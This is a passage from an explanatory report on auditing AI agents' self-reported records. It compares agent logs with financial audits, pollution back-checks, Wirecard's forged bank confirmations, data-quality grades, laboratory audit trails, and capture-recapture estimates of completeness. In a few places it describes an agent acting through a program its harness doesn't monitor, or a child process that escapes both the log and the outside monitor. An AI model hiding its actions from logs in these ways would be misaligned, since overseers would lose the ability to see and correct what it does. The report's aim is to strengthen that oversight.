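The last two rows may count some of the same harm twice, because a lower share price partly reflects weaker performance, so adding them to conclude that the exemption cost four times what it saved could overstate the cost. The $935 million also comes from delaying a fall in share prices that would have happened anyway. Investors who bought in the meantime paid too much, and those who sold to them gained. Even so, the $719 million alone exceeds the savings. Every exempt company saved on fees, while the losses fell on shareholders of the few that misreported.

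More recent evidence is more favorable to the exemption. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, extended it to most companies with revenue below $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (Whited, 2024) compared the change at these companies with the change at companies the new rule didn't affect, which removes any trend that affects both groups equally. The study found no sign that controls or accounts got worse at the newly exempt companies. These companies rarely bought the audit voluntarily, which suggests that they didn't think it was worth the price.

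One of that study's measures, the number of material weaknesses reported, depends mainly on managers' own reports once a company is exempt. If managers became less candid, that number would stay flat or fall, and the controls would look no worse than before. The study also counted misstatements in the accounts, which managers can't hide as easily, but these can take years to surface.

Counts of corrected accounts have a similar problem. According to SEC figures in the GAO report, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material correction each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had the auditor's opinion. Emerging growth companies, which are younger and also exempt, had a rate of 4.0%. The first two rates could be similar because the opinion made little difference, or because exempt companies made more errors but found a smaller share of them,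 just as a harness with poor instruments reports few gaps.

In May, the SEC proposed a much wider exemption. Only companies with at least $2 billion of shares in public hands for two consecutive years would need the auditor's opinion, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). The SEC estimates that 26.7% of companies would become newly exempt, as Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports. Managers would still have to assess their own controls, as Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings* notes. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, told the SEC not to adopt the proposal in its current form because it would turn a temporary concession for new companies into the permanent default.

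Audit firms also have a stake in the outcome. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the firms could lose more than $400 million in fees. Their arguments may still be right, but a buyer of AI audits should expect similar interests on both sides, with vendors calling outside checks wasteful and assessors calling them essential.

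Auditors failed to warn about two-thirds of the companies in the 2023 study, which may be the most useful result here for someone deciding how far to trust a completeness score. An outside opinion on the refund company's logging would be worth having, but it shouldn't end the inquiry.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

One reason outside auditors miss problems is that the company they examine usually chooses and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when this changes. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited by private firms, and each plant hired its own. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For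 the other 233, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so plants couldn't look for a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They had a separate team return to a random sample of plants and repeat some of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

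Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had picked numbers that would pass. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. The plants that had polluted most made the largest reductions. Plants presumably cleaned up because the regulator could now see which ones were breaking the law and might punish them. A more accurate agent record would have no such effect if nobody acted on it.

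Because the researchers introduced the changes together, we can't tell how much each contributed. But auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at plants that paid them directly. This suggests that the terms of the job mattered more than the honesty of particular auditors.

Back-checks can deter false reports without covering every reading. If a team repeats a random fifth of the measurements, there is an 89% chance that it will repeat at least one of ten readings an auditor invented. A body overseeing AI agents could have a second assessor redo a fifth of the first one's reconciliations, without announcing which.

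AI companies have adopted only some of these terms. Transluce's work for OpenAI is unpaid, which removes the fee as a source of pressure, but OpenAI still decides who examines it. Random assignment would need a regulator or industry body with the authority to send an assessor the company hadn't picked.

### Wirecard and the forged witness

Auditors often write to a company's bank to confirm how much money the company holds there. AS 1105 defines a confirmation response as a direct written communication to the auditor from the outside party. The bank's response should be among the best evidence available, since the bank is independent of the company and knows the balance.

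On 18 June 2020, the German payments company Wirecard announced that its auditor, EY, couldn't obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts. This was about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. According to the announcement, there were signs that somebody had supplied false confirmations to deceive the auditor. The money was supposed to be at two banks in the Philippines, but both disowned the documents. The country's central bank said none of the money had entered the Philippine financial system. On 22 June, Wirecard conceded that the money probably didn't exist. It filed for insolvency three days later.

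The auditor had missed earlier chances to discover this. The *Financial Times* reported that month that, for several years, EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly about large balances that Wirecard claimed to have there. Instead, EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who supposedly managed the accounts, the same people whose claims the evidence was meant to check.

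The current American rule, the PCAOB's AS 2310, applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It requires the auditor to control the confirmation process by choosing what to confirm, sending requests directly to the outside party and receiving the answers directly. This is meant to reduce the chance that somebody intercepts or alters a message. For cash, an auditor who doesn't use confirmations must get equally direct evidence, such as by viewing the bank's own records. The rule would not have governed Wirecard, a German company, but the international standard on confirmations already required auditors to keep control of their requests.

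An auditor of refund records can take the same precautions. The auditor should get the payment processor's contact details from the processor's public website or an earlier contract, not from the shop. To view the ledger online, the auditor should log in to the processor's real site with a separate account, since a screenshot on the shop's computer proves very little. A valid signature on a file also proves very little if the shop supplied the key for checking it.

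The wording of the request matters too. If the auditor sends the processor three refunds from the agent's log and asks whether they are correct, the answer tests occurrence and accuracy but not completeness, because the processor could truthfully confirm all three without mentioning a fourth. To test completeness, the auditor should ask for every refund from every account the shop holds, including accounts missing from the shop's list.

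### How banks grade their emissions data

Finance also has a self-attested quality score much like those in agent records. Banks and investors use a standard from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF) to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies they fund. They often lack good data, so the standard has them grade the data from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). For business loans, the 2022 edition defines the grades roughly as follows.

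| Grade | Where the emissions figure came from |
|---|---|
| 1 | The borrower reported it, and a third party verified it |
| 2 | The borrower reported it without verification, or the bank calculated it from the borrower's energy use |
| 3 | The bank calculated it from the borrower's production, such as tonnes of steel |
| 4 | The bank estimated it from the borrower's revenue and an industry average |
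| 5 | The bank estimated it from the size of the loan and averages for the industry |

The bank then averages the grades, weighting each by the amount of money outstanding:

average grade = (a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The average weights each loan's grade, g, by its amount, a. Suppose a bank has lent $90 million to a software company with verified emissions (grade 1) and $10 million to a cement maker whose emissions are only roughly estimated (grade 5). The average is (90 × 1 + 10 × 5) / 100, or 1.4, which looks excellent.

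But cement production releases far more carbon dioxide than writing software. If the bank's share of emissions is 100 tonnes from the software company and 9,900 tonnes from the cement maker, 99% of the total is based on data with the worst grade. Weighting by emissions instead of dollars would give an average grade of 4.96. A refund log's completeness score could mislead in the same way if it gave a routine order lookup as much weight as a $3,000 payment. Publishing the emissions under each grade separately would avoid the problem.

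The scale's advantage over the refund model's 0.90 is that each grade refers to a type of evidence that somebody else can look for. A bank that claims grade 1 should be able to produce the third party's verification. But the grade doesn't measure error. A careful estimate at grade 4 could be closer to the truth than a careless figure at grade 2, and a bank could improve its average by moving to better-documented but less accurate data.

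The standard uses assurance mainly in grade 1, which depends on outside verification of the borrower's figure. It doesn't require the bank to have its own grading checked. A reader who sees an average of 1.4 should therefore ask whether anyone outside the bank has compared a sample of the grades with the underlying documents.

### Where the comparison with AI records holds and breaks

The direction of testing applies unchanged to AI agents because it depends only on which list the auditor starts from. The rule that a company's report needs its own test before anyone relies on it also applies unchanged. Before starting, an auditor must settle what the criteria are and whether the necessary evidence can be obtained, and Zhao borrows this requirement too. But Zhao states that the resulting verdicts are not professional assurance opinions, which would also have to address the auditor's independence,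 sampling and materiality.

The comparison is weakest on materiality. Financial auditors tolerate errors too small to affect an investor's decision, so a missing $45 refund would rarely matter to a large shop's accounts. For an AI agent, the size of an action may be a poor guide to its importance. One email that discloses a customer's medical history costs nothing to send and could do more harm than a thousand wrong refunds. A sample good enough to estimate total spending could easily miss that email.

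The customer, the carrier and the bank also have their own reasons to keep a record of a sale, and the wholesaler can't easily change all of those records. The same is true of a refund, but much of what an agent does, such as reading a file or considering an option, involves no other party. Unless somebody arranges beforehand for something outside the agent to record these steps, there may be no outside document from which to start a completeness test. An agent's run also happens only once, so an auditor can't go back and measure it again, as Gujarat's inspectors could with a plant's chimney.

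An agent's controls are also less stable than a company's. An auditor who tests a company's payment approvals in June may reasonably rely on them in September if nobody has changed the procedure. An agent's developer might replace the model, the prompt and the harness several times in those months, so tests of the controls, like the rebuild tests, can go out of date quickly.

One practical advantage of AI records is that software can often check all of them. Under the international audit standard, examining every item can be worthwhile when a computer performs the same calculation repeatedly. Matching 100,000 refunds with a ledger takes little more effort than matching 60, so an auditor can save sampling for work that needs a person, such as judging whether a manager's approval made sense. The auditor should ask for an outside record of every action in categories where a single omission would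 be serious, such as sending customer data outside the company.

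## What scientific data standards show about self-assessed quality

Scientists also write many of the records that others use to judge their work. An author declares that a study's data are available, an archive grades its own holdings, and a drug laboratory logs its own tests. Several fields have standard forms for such claims, and researchers have tested some of the claims by asking for the data or rerunning the code.

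### What a valid PROV record promises

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, completed a general format for provenance called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes how something came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a customer's order. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, bears some responsibility for what happened. Part of the refund run could look like this:

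```
entity(order8841)
entity(refund120)
activity(run8841)
agent(refundAgent)
used(run8841, order8841)
wasGeneratedBy(refund120, run8841)
wasAssociatedWith(run8841, refundAgent)
```

A bundle is a named set of such statements. PROV treats the bundle as an entity, so it can have its own provenance, including who wrote it and when. In W3C's example, Bob and Alice each saw the creation of a different version of a report, and each has a separate bundle. A refund record could likewise keep the harness's statements apart from the payment processor's. But the attribution is also just a statement, so a harness could write a bundle and name the processor as its author. To rule that out, the processor would have to sign its own bundle.

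Software can check whether a PROV record is valid. According to *Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (De Nies, 2013), a valid record describes a consistent history. A record would fail if it showed the agent reading an order before the order existed. The specification recommends this check but doesn't require it.

A valid record can still be incomplete. W3C's *Semantics of the PROV Data Model* (2013) shows that a record is valid exactly when some possible history would make all its statements true. If someone deletes every statement about a $300 refund, the same history still makes the remaining statements true, so the record stays valid. A hash chain reveals a deletion from the middle of a log, but a validity check can miss a deletion anywhere. Klyne (2012) wrote in an email to the group drafting the standard that a reader with incomplete information may detect some violations but can't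 be sure of finding them all.

PROV, W3C's provenance standard, nearly included a way to mark a list of members as complete. A May 2012 draft let the list carry a true/false value (W3C, 2012). True meant the list was complete, false meant there were other members, and no value meant there might be. In June, Soiland-Reyes (2012) objected to losing this kind of claim, because it mattered in a scientific workflow that "ALL these genes - and no other genes - came back". Soiland-Reyes also wanted to state that an export listed every process that ran, but accepted that this might be outside PROV's scope. The July draft had no such value (W3C, 2012), and under the final standard a collection may always have more members than those listed.

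One way to establish a complete list remains in a separate document on dictionaries, which are collections whose members have keys. W3C (2013) notes that a dictionary's complete content is known only if a reader can trace it back to an empty one through a series of insertions and removals. A refund log built this way, like a hash chain, couldn't reveal a refund that the emitter never entered.

### Self-assessment and automated tests of FAIR data

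Under the 2016 FAIR principles, research data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Data are hard to grade against these principles because many of the principles rely on tacit ideas such as "rich metadata", as *An automated solution for measuring the progress toward FAIR research data* points out. Researchers can fill in a questionnaire about their own data or use a program such as F-UJI, which tests the information on a dataset's web page and in outside registries. According to *FAIRness and data quality assessment of urban air quality monitoring datasets*, F-UJI checks, for example, that a dataset's identifier follows a recognised scheme and leads to a working page.

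In two published cases, the self-assessment was higher than the other results.

| Data | Self-assessment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A German climate archive | 0.90 | 0.67 on average across five approaches |
| A Chinese hospital's infection records | 13 of 15 indicators fully met, 2 partly | F-UJI: 21 of 26 points, or about 0.80 |

The climate result comes from *Recommendations for Discipline-Specific FAIRness Evaluation* (2022) by Peters-von Gehlen, Höck and colleagues, who work at the centre that runs the archive. The earlier assessment used the archive's own criteria and did not grade individual datasets, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.67 isn't a clean measure of how inflated the first score was. One of the five later approaches was also a self-assessment, using a published set of indicators.

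Manual approaches gave higher scores than automated ones, and a mixture of the two gave the highest. One possible reason is that staff graded their own archive generously. Another is that they could judge whether a dataset explains its methods and uncertainties, which the programs of 2021 could not. Peters-von Gehlen and colleagues favour the second explanation, although the scores alone can't rule out the first. People from another archive could score the same data to test whether generosity raised the scores.

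The hospital case is more reassuring. In *From Raw Hospital Records to an AI-Ready Surveillance Dataset*, two of the dataset's authors scored each indicator separately, recorded their evidence and settled their differences by discussion. Their total is 93% if partly met indicators count as half. F-UJI gave a lower score, but the one indicator it marked not met matched a weakness the authors had already reported. That agreement is more informative to an auditor than the difference between the two scores.

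Automated tools also disagree. *A comprehensive comparison of automated FAIRness Evaluation Tools* (Sun, Emonet and Dumontier, 2022) found significant differences between three of them on public datasets. *Automatic transparency evaluation for open knowledge extraction systems* reports that tools agreed almost completely on the findability criteria they shared, but only about two-thirds of the time on accessibility and reusability. For one COVID-19 dataset, the reusability scores were 0.67, 0.40 and 0. One tool also returned a server error instead of a findability score, which a reader shouldn't count as a zero.

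*AgentFAIR* (2026) attributes such differences to the tools' definitions, the evidence they collect and the way they combine results. In the climate study, for example, 10 of F-UJI's 24 tests were on reusability, compared with 2 of 22 for another automated tool. A dataset with excellent web links and poor documentation could score well on one and badly on the other. A low score can also mean that the tool couldn't parse the page. In *F-UJI FAIR Assessment Limitations*, Huber, who helped develop F-UJI, lists complex standards for geographic metadata among the things it can't easily read.

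Automated testing therefore prevents the emitter from assigning its own score, but the score is still not a direct measure of quality. A vendor that reports such a score for its agent's records should name the tool and its version. A buyer comparing two vendors should run the same version of the tool on both sets of records.

### CoreTrustSeal and peer review

CoreTrustSeal certifies data archives. An archive writes a self-assessment against sixteen requirements, covering matters such as licences and plans for keeping data usable, and links each answer to evidence. Two reviewers from the same professional community examine the answers and can send them back with questions. A board then decides whether to award a three-year certificate. CoreTrustSeal publishes successful applications, so readers can check the evidence too.

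Reviewers are unlikely to accept a bare claim that "we preserve our data", because they will ask to see the preservation plan. But reviewers work from documents and don't visit the archive, so they could approve a good plan that staff ignore. They also have a reason to be lenient, since archives that review one another may expect leniency in return. A useful test would compare each archive's first draft with the version that passed, and then check a sample of both against what the archive does.

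The climate archive with the self-assessed score of 0.90 has a CoreTrustSeal certificate. The certificate covers how the archive operates, not how FAIR its datasets are, so it isn't evidence that CoreTrustSeal endorsed the score. An agent vendor could cause the same confusion by displaying a genuine security certificate beside an unchecked completeness score.

### The pedigree matrix

Life-cycle assessment estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Analysts rarely have ideal data for every step, so many grade what they have with a pedigree matrix, which Weidema and Wesnæs introduced in 1996. The analysts give five scores, each from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), the same scale banks use for emissions data. Unlike the banks' grades, these scores widen the result's range of uncertainty.

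Suppose an analyst needs the electricity used to make a tonne of glass bottles and finds a figure of 300 kWh. Version 3 of ecoinvent, a widely used database, assigns each score the variance shown below.

| Indicator | Evidence in this example | Score | Added variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Meter readings that nobody verified | 2 | 0.0006 |
| Completeness | One factory | 4 | 0.0020 |
| Age | Eight years old | 3 | 0.0020 |
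| Geography | A different country with similar conditions | 3 | 0.0001 |
| Technology | Another company with the same type of furnace | 2 | 0.0006 |

Electricity figures also have a basic variance of 0.0006, which applies even to perfect data. The total variance v is 0.0059, and the analyst converts it into a factor:

factor = exp(2√v) = exp(2 × 0.077) ≈ 1.17

Dividing and multiplying 300 by this factor gives a range of about 257 to 350 kWh, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

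If a colleague decides that the furnace is different enough to count as another technology and scores that row 3, the added variance for technology rises to 0.008, the factor to 1.26 and the range to about 238 to 378. Changing one indicator by one step widens the range by about half, so an analyst who wanted a confident result could get one by scoring generously.

A study of FAIR scoring, which is a close case, indicates how often such disagreements might occur. In *Assessing the use of HL7 FHIR for implementing the FAIR guiding principles*, two people scored emergency-department data, in two formats, on 41 indicators. They agreed on 76% of the indicators for one format and 78% for the other. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.51 and 0.38:

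kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The second kappa is lower despite higher raw agreement because the scores for that format implied more chance agreement, about 65% compared with 50%. The 95% intervals are wide, at 0.26 to 0.75 for the first kappa and 0.10 to 0.66 for the second. If two analysts agreed on each pedigree indicator 76% of the time, and agreement on each indicator was independent of the others, they would give the same five scores about one time in four.

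The matrix still has an advantage over the refund record's 0.95, because it produces a range that later measurements can contradict. If the true values fall outside far more than 5% of an analyst's ranges, either the scores or the variances are wrong. The original variances came largely from expert judgement, and Ciroth and colleagues (2016) later tried to derive better ones from data.

The method would work poorly for missing refunds, though. Its completeness score measures how well a sample represents a market, and even the worst score by itself widens a range by only about 20% in each direction. A missing refund can only make the recorded total too low, so the record needs a correction or a warning rather than a wider range.

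### Confidence values from different tools

Historians who scan old newspapers use software to turn the images into text, then correct the mistakes. In *From OCR to Analysis*, Guo and Wei (2026) propose keeping a record of each correction, including what made it, how confident that source was and whether a person approved it. In their example, a model changes "Madifon" to "Madison" with a confidence of 0.74, and nobody has reviewed the change.

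The meaning of a confidence value depends on what made the correction. A model's value is its own score for the edit, while a fixed rule's value reflects the rule's certainty. When a person makes the correction, approval is the main sign of reliability, and there may be no number. Guo and Wei use the values only to rank corrections within one fixed set of software, because they don't assume that the values are calibrated probabilities or comparable between tools.

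In their main test, they kept corrections with a confidence of at least 0.70. If corrections scored 0.70 are right half the time when they come from a model and nine times in ten when they come from a rule, the same cut-off is lenient for the model's corrections and strict for the rule's. Setting a separate cut-off for each source, based on a sample of its checked corrections, would avoid this.

Agent records have the same problem when a company changes its model, because a rise in the average reconstruction confidence may only mean that the new model writes higher numbers.

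### Data that authors said they would share

Journals increasingly ask authors to state whether others can have their data. Samuel and Mietchen (2026), in *How did data sharing evolve in the decade since the FAIR Principles?*, analysed 6.87 million open-access biomedical articles and found such a statement in 1.8% of articles from 2011 and 67.9% from 2025. The number of articles offering data only on request rose from 77 to 173,474 a year. In 2025 they made up 19.3% of articles, while 10.5% named a repository where readers could look for the data.

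Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) tested whether researchers who offer to share their data do so when asked. They examined 3,556 articles that BioMed Central's journals published in January 2019. In 1,792 of these, the data availability statement indicated a willingness to share, and the team wrote to those articles' authors.

| Outcome | Authors | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 1,538 | 86% |
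| Replied without providing the data | 131 | 7% |
| Provided the data | 123 | 7% |

The 93% of authors who didn't share their data had not necessarily lied. Some probably never saw the email, had changed jobs or thought it was spam. Of those who replied, 48% provided the data, but that figure is probably too high for the whole group because those who didn't reply may have been less willing to share. Some who declined said they had lost the data or lacked the participants' consent to share them. A statement made without that consent was inaccurate, though perhaps made in good faith, but one made before the data were lost may have been accurate when written.

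Data also become harder to get with time. Samuel and Mietchen cite work by Vines and colleagues in which the odds that a dataset still existed fell by about 17% a year. At that rate, the odds after five years are about 39% of their starting value. An auditor should therefore request a sample of agent records soon after the runs, and again near the end of the company's promised retention period.

The offer to share data succeeded about one time in fifteen, and the author's motive makes no difference to someone who needs the data. An overseer can likewise use the failure rate to decide whether to rely on a company's records without knowing why requests failed, though it would have to find out why before deciding whether to punish the company.

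The large study also shows how a scoring rule can penalise candour. Samuel and Mietchen gave each article a data-sharing score from 0 to 10. An article with no statement scored at least 6 if their software found a database identifier in its text. The same article would score 1 if it included a statement that its data were available on request. The average score fell from 4.55 in 2011 to 3.73 in 2025, partly because many more articles had low-scoring statements. Samuel and Mietchen also suspect that the software mistook some gene names for identifiers, which would have raised the scores of articles without statements. The fall is therefore weak evidence that authors share less data than before.

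### Rerunning published notebooks

A computational notebook combines code, results and explanation in one file, so a reader can in principle run the code and get the same results. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024), the same two researchers tried this on a large scale.

| Stage | Notebooks remaining |
|---|---|
| Found in code repositories linked to biomedical articles | 27,271 |
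| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Came with a standard list of required software | 15,817 |
| All the listed software could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

The success rate is 3% of all the notebooks, 8% of those the researchers ran, and 73% of those that finished. All three figures are correct, so anyone reporting a rebuild rate for agent runs also needs to state the denominator.

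A failed notebook doesn't show that the original result was wrong or that its author was dishonest. The code may have worked on the author's computer and later broken when a software package changed. Random numbers in the code can also produce different results. As with a recomputed score, a matching result doesn't show that the analysis was sound.

Some failures contradict a specific claim. If every package on an author's list installs but the code then stops because another package is missing, the list was incomplete. The author probably had that package installed already and never noticed the code needed it. This is one more reason to have an outsider who has only the record perform rebuild tests of agent runs.

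### Why laboratories can't switch off their audit trails

Drug manufacturers test each batch before selling it, and a failed test can be expensive. An analyst under pressure might repeat the test until the batch passes and delete the failures. If a substandard batch has a 30% chance of passing any one test, the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The passing result would be genuine, so a reviewer would need the deleted results to see the problem.

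The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this "testing into compliance" and prohibits it in its 2018 guidance on data integrity. US rules require laboratory records to include complete data from all necessary tests. They also require computer systems that hold these records to have a secure, time-stamped audit trail that automatically logs each time somebody creates, changes or deletes a record, without hiding the earlier value.

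An audit trail is little use if an analyst can turn it off before a doubtful test. Guidance from Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, also from 2018, therefore says that users should not be able to amend it or switch it off, and that the system should record it if an administrator does. Both regulators want administrator rights to go to people with no stake in the results. An audit trail also deters very little if nobody reads it, so the FDA expects staff to review changes to critical data before they approve a record.

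These rules remove the opportunity to choose which tests appear, so nobody has to judge whether an analyst is honest. They also help honest analysts defend their results. But the audit trail covers only what happens inside the system. An analyst could run an unofficial test on an instrument that isn't connected to the system, just as an AI agent could act through a program that its harness doesn't monitor.

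For the refund agent, the equivalent rule is that neither the model nor the engineers responsible for its results can change the logging settings. If someone has to stop logging for maintenance, the system should first notify an outside party. The refund processor's ledger can then show whether the agent paid anyone during the gap.

### Which designs changed more than the format

A standard format can spread widely without improving what people put in it. Since 2018, publishers have had a recommended tag that lets software find an article's data statement. Samuel and Mietchen found that articles with the correct tag had a slightly lower average sharing score than articles whose statement had only a heading (3.70 compared with 4.01). Use of the tag depends mostly on the publisher: Frontiers used it for 99% of its articles with statements, and MDPI for 0.01%. Because publishers add the tag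 and authors decide what to share, a correct tag is not evidence of good sharing.

The designs also differ in how much control they leave to the party making the claim.

| Design | What it adds to the claim | What the claimant still controls |
|---|---|---|
| PROV validity | A check for contradictions | Which events to describe |
| Pedigree matrix | Written definitions and a range that measurements can contradict | The scores |
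| F-UJI | A repeatable test of the published data | What to publish |
| CoreTrustSeal | Reviewers who can demand evidence | Which documents they see |
| Rerunning a notebook | An attempt to use the record | Which notebooks to publish |
| Laboratory audit trail | A log that analysts can't edit | Work done outside the system |

The first two mainly organise what the emitter already believes, although the pedigree matrix at least makes an overconfident analyst easier to catch. The others add evidence that the emitter didn't choose, or reduce its control over the record. Only the audit trail does much to address omissions, because it records the work as it happens. A later review or rerun has to start from what the emitter kept.

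Formatting has some value if it preserves the evidence behind a grade. Maddi (2026), in *From OA colors to observable access states*, argues that databases of scholarly articles should store individual observations, such as the licence on each copy, and calculate labels like "open" from them. *SWE-Proof* handles its verdicts this way, and the refund record's 0.95 could also be calculated from stored observations.

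## Estimating completeness and writing the verdict

An auditor who has an outside record of some of an agent's actions can replace the emitter's completeness score with an estimate. Suppose the refund company's log for March lists 950 actions. The harness scores the log at 0.95 because its expected count was 1,000. The company's hosting provider ran a network monitor that recorded 400 of the agent's actions that month, and the auditor finds 360 of them in the log.

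The log therefore contains 360/400, or 90%, of the actions the monitor recorded. If those 400 are typical, the log contains about 90% of all the agent's actions, so the total is about 950/0.9, or about 1,056.

| | Monitor recorded it | Monitor missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 360 | 590 | 950 |
| Not in the log | 40 | about 66 | about 106 |
| Total | 400 | about 656 | about 1,056 |

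The auditor has to infer the 66 actions because neither the log nor the monitor recorded them. The monitor missed 590 logged actions for every 360 it recorded. It also recorded 40 unlogged actions. If it missed unlogged actions at the same rate, it missed about 66 of them (40 × 590 / 360).

A different 400 actions would have given a slightly different match rate. The standard error of the 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 93%. The standard error of the total is about 14 actions, using a formula that *Coverage Error Models for Census and Survey Data* (Wolter, 1983) describes as traditional. The 95% interval for the total is therefore roughly 1,028 to 1,083. The harness's 0.95 is above the match rate's interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

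### Counting births that nobody registered

Biologists already used this calculation to estimate animal populations when Sekar and Deming (1949), in *On a Method of Estimating Birth and Death Rates*, applied it to births and deaths missing from official registers. Interviewers ask households about recent births, then clerks look for each birth in the register. The share they find estimates the register's completeness.

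Registration offices had much the same problem with self-assessment as AI systems do. According to Moriyama's *Measurement of Birth and Death Registration Completeness*, the United Nations published completeness figures supplied by national authorities, which were often best guesses. Moriyama was willing to believe a country that rated its registration as unsatisfactory. But some countries that rated theirs as complete may have fallen short of the UN's 90% threshold, and there was no easy way to check.

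A census has the same weakness. Wolter, who worked at the US Census Bureau, reports that the bureau faced more than 50 federal lawsuits over the completeness of the 1980 census. The bureau needed a separate survey to settle the question, just as the auditor needs the monitor.

### What the estimate assumes

The 90% estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. Most of the assumptions in the table come from Wolter's list, with examples for the refund agent.

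| Assumption | How it could fail | Effect on estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Both records cover the same kind of action and the same period | The log ends at midnight local time and the monitor at midnight UTC | Too low |
| The auditor matches entries correctly | Different formats hide real matches | Too low |
| Every entry is a real action by the agent | The monitor also recorded an engineer's test requests | Too low |
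| Being in one record doesn't change an action's chance of being in the other | The monitor gets some of its data from the harness | Too high |
| The same actions aren't hard for both to record | Very short connections escape both | Too high |

Invented log entries inflate the estimated total. If 50 of the 950 logged events never happened, the match rate is still 90%, but the estimate should be 1,000 instead of 1,056.

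Matching errors are the easiest to reduce. Moriyama notes that stricter matching rules produce fewer matches and recommends taking every unmatched record back to the household or the local registrar. If the auditor finds that 12 of the 40 unmatched actions are in the log under another request number, estimated completeness rises to 93%.

The assumptions about shared blind spots are harder to test. Suppose the auditor separates the actions into payments and messages.

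| | Log | Monitor | In both | Estimated completeness | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 700 | 340 | 330 | 97% | 721 |
| Messages | 250 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 500 |
| Both kinds, calculated separately | 950 | 400 | 360 | 78% | 1,221 |

The counts add up to the same 950, 400 and 360 as before, but completeness falls from 90% to 78%. Messages are hard for both the harness and the monitor to record, so they make up only 60 (15%) of the 400 actions the monitor recorded, although they are about 41% of what the agent did. The combined calculation therefore mostly measured how well the harness logs payments.

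Sekar and Deming named this problem correlation bias and suggested dividing the population into groups as a remedy. This works only if the auditor knows which groups differ, and it does not help at all with actions that neither the harness nor the monitor can record. If the agent took another 500 actions through a child process that escapes both, every count in the first table would stay the same, but the true completeness would be 950/1,556, or 61%.

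### How much shared blind spots could matter

The auditor can at least show how much the result depends on assuming independence. In the worked example, the log contains 360 of the actions the monitor recorded and lacks 40, so the odds that it contains such an action are 9 to 1. If the records are independent, the odds are also 9 to 1 for actions the monitor missed. If those odds are only 3 to 1, the odds ratio between the records is 3, and about 197 actions are in neither record.

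| Odds ratio | Actions in neither record | Estimated completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 93% |
| 1 (independent) | 66 | 90% |
| 2 | 131 | 85% |
| 3 | 197 | 80% |
| 5 | 328 | 72% |

The interval of 87% to 93% covers only sampling error, so an odds ratio of 2 is enough to put the estimate outside it.

*Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) used this approach on killings by US police. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had compared two lists covering eight years and, assuming the lists were independent, estimated 7,427 deaths. But both lists were more likely to include killings that attracted public attention. For one of them, 26 states had relied entirely on the news media to find cases. Lum and Ball took typical odds ratios from records of killings in five other countries, where they had three or more lists and could estimate the dependence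 between them. With that correction, the estimate rose to about 10,000 deaths, roughly half of them on neither list.

Their total implies an odds ratio of about 2.4. The same ratio would lower the refund log's completeness to 83%. Dependence between agent logs may be stronger or weaker than between lists of homicides, and nobody seems to have measured it. But Lum and Ball found positive dependence in most pairs of lists, so an auditor should expect the simple estimate of completeness to be too high.

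Negative dependence is also possible. If the hosting provider aimed its monitor at the parts of the system where the harness was known to fail, the 400 actions would include too many unlogged ones and the completeness estimate would be too low.

The best protection is for the monitor to record a random sample of everything the agent does. The match rate is then a fair estimate even if the harness tends to miss particular kinds of action. The company must not know which actions are in the sample, or it could log those carefully and neglect the rest. Moriyama similarly advises hiding the purpose of a birth survey from the interviewers so that the survey doesn't prompt families to register.

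### When every outside entry is in the log

If all 400 of the monitor's actions had been in the log, the formula would have estimated that no actions were missing, with a standard error of zero. That would be far too confident. The formula used earlier for rebuild tests gives a better answer. Suppose the auditor draws 300 outside entries at random and finds every one in the log:

highest plausible share missing = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

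If 1% of the outside entries were missing from the log, a sample of 300 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. So if the outside record has 100,000 actions, about 1,000 could be missing from the log even when the sample finds none.

A shortcut for calculating the limit is to divide 3 by the number of entries checked. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and advised using it for more than 30 cases. The auditor would have to check about 3,000 entries to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

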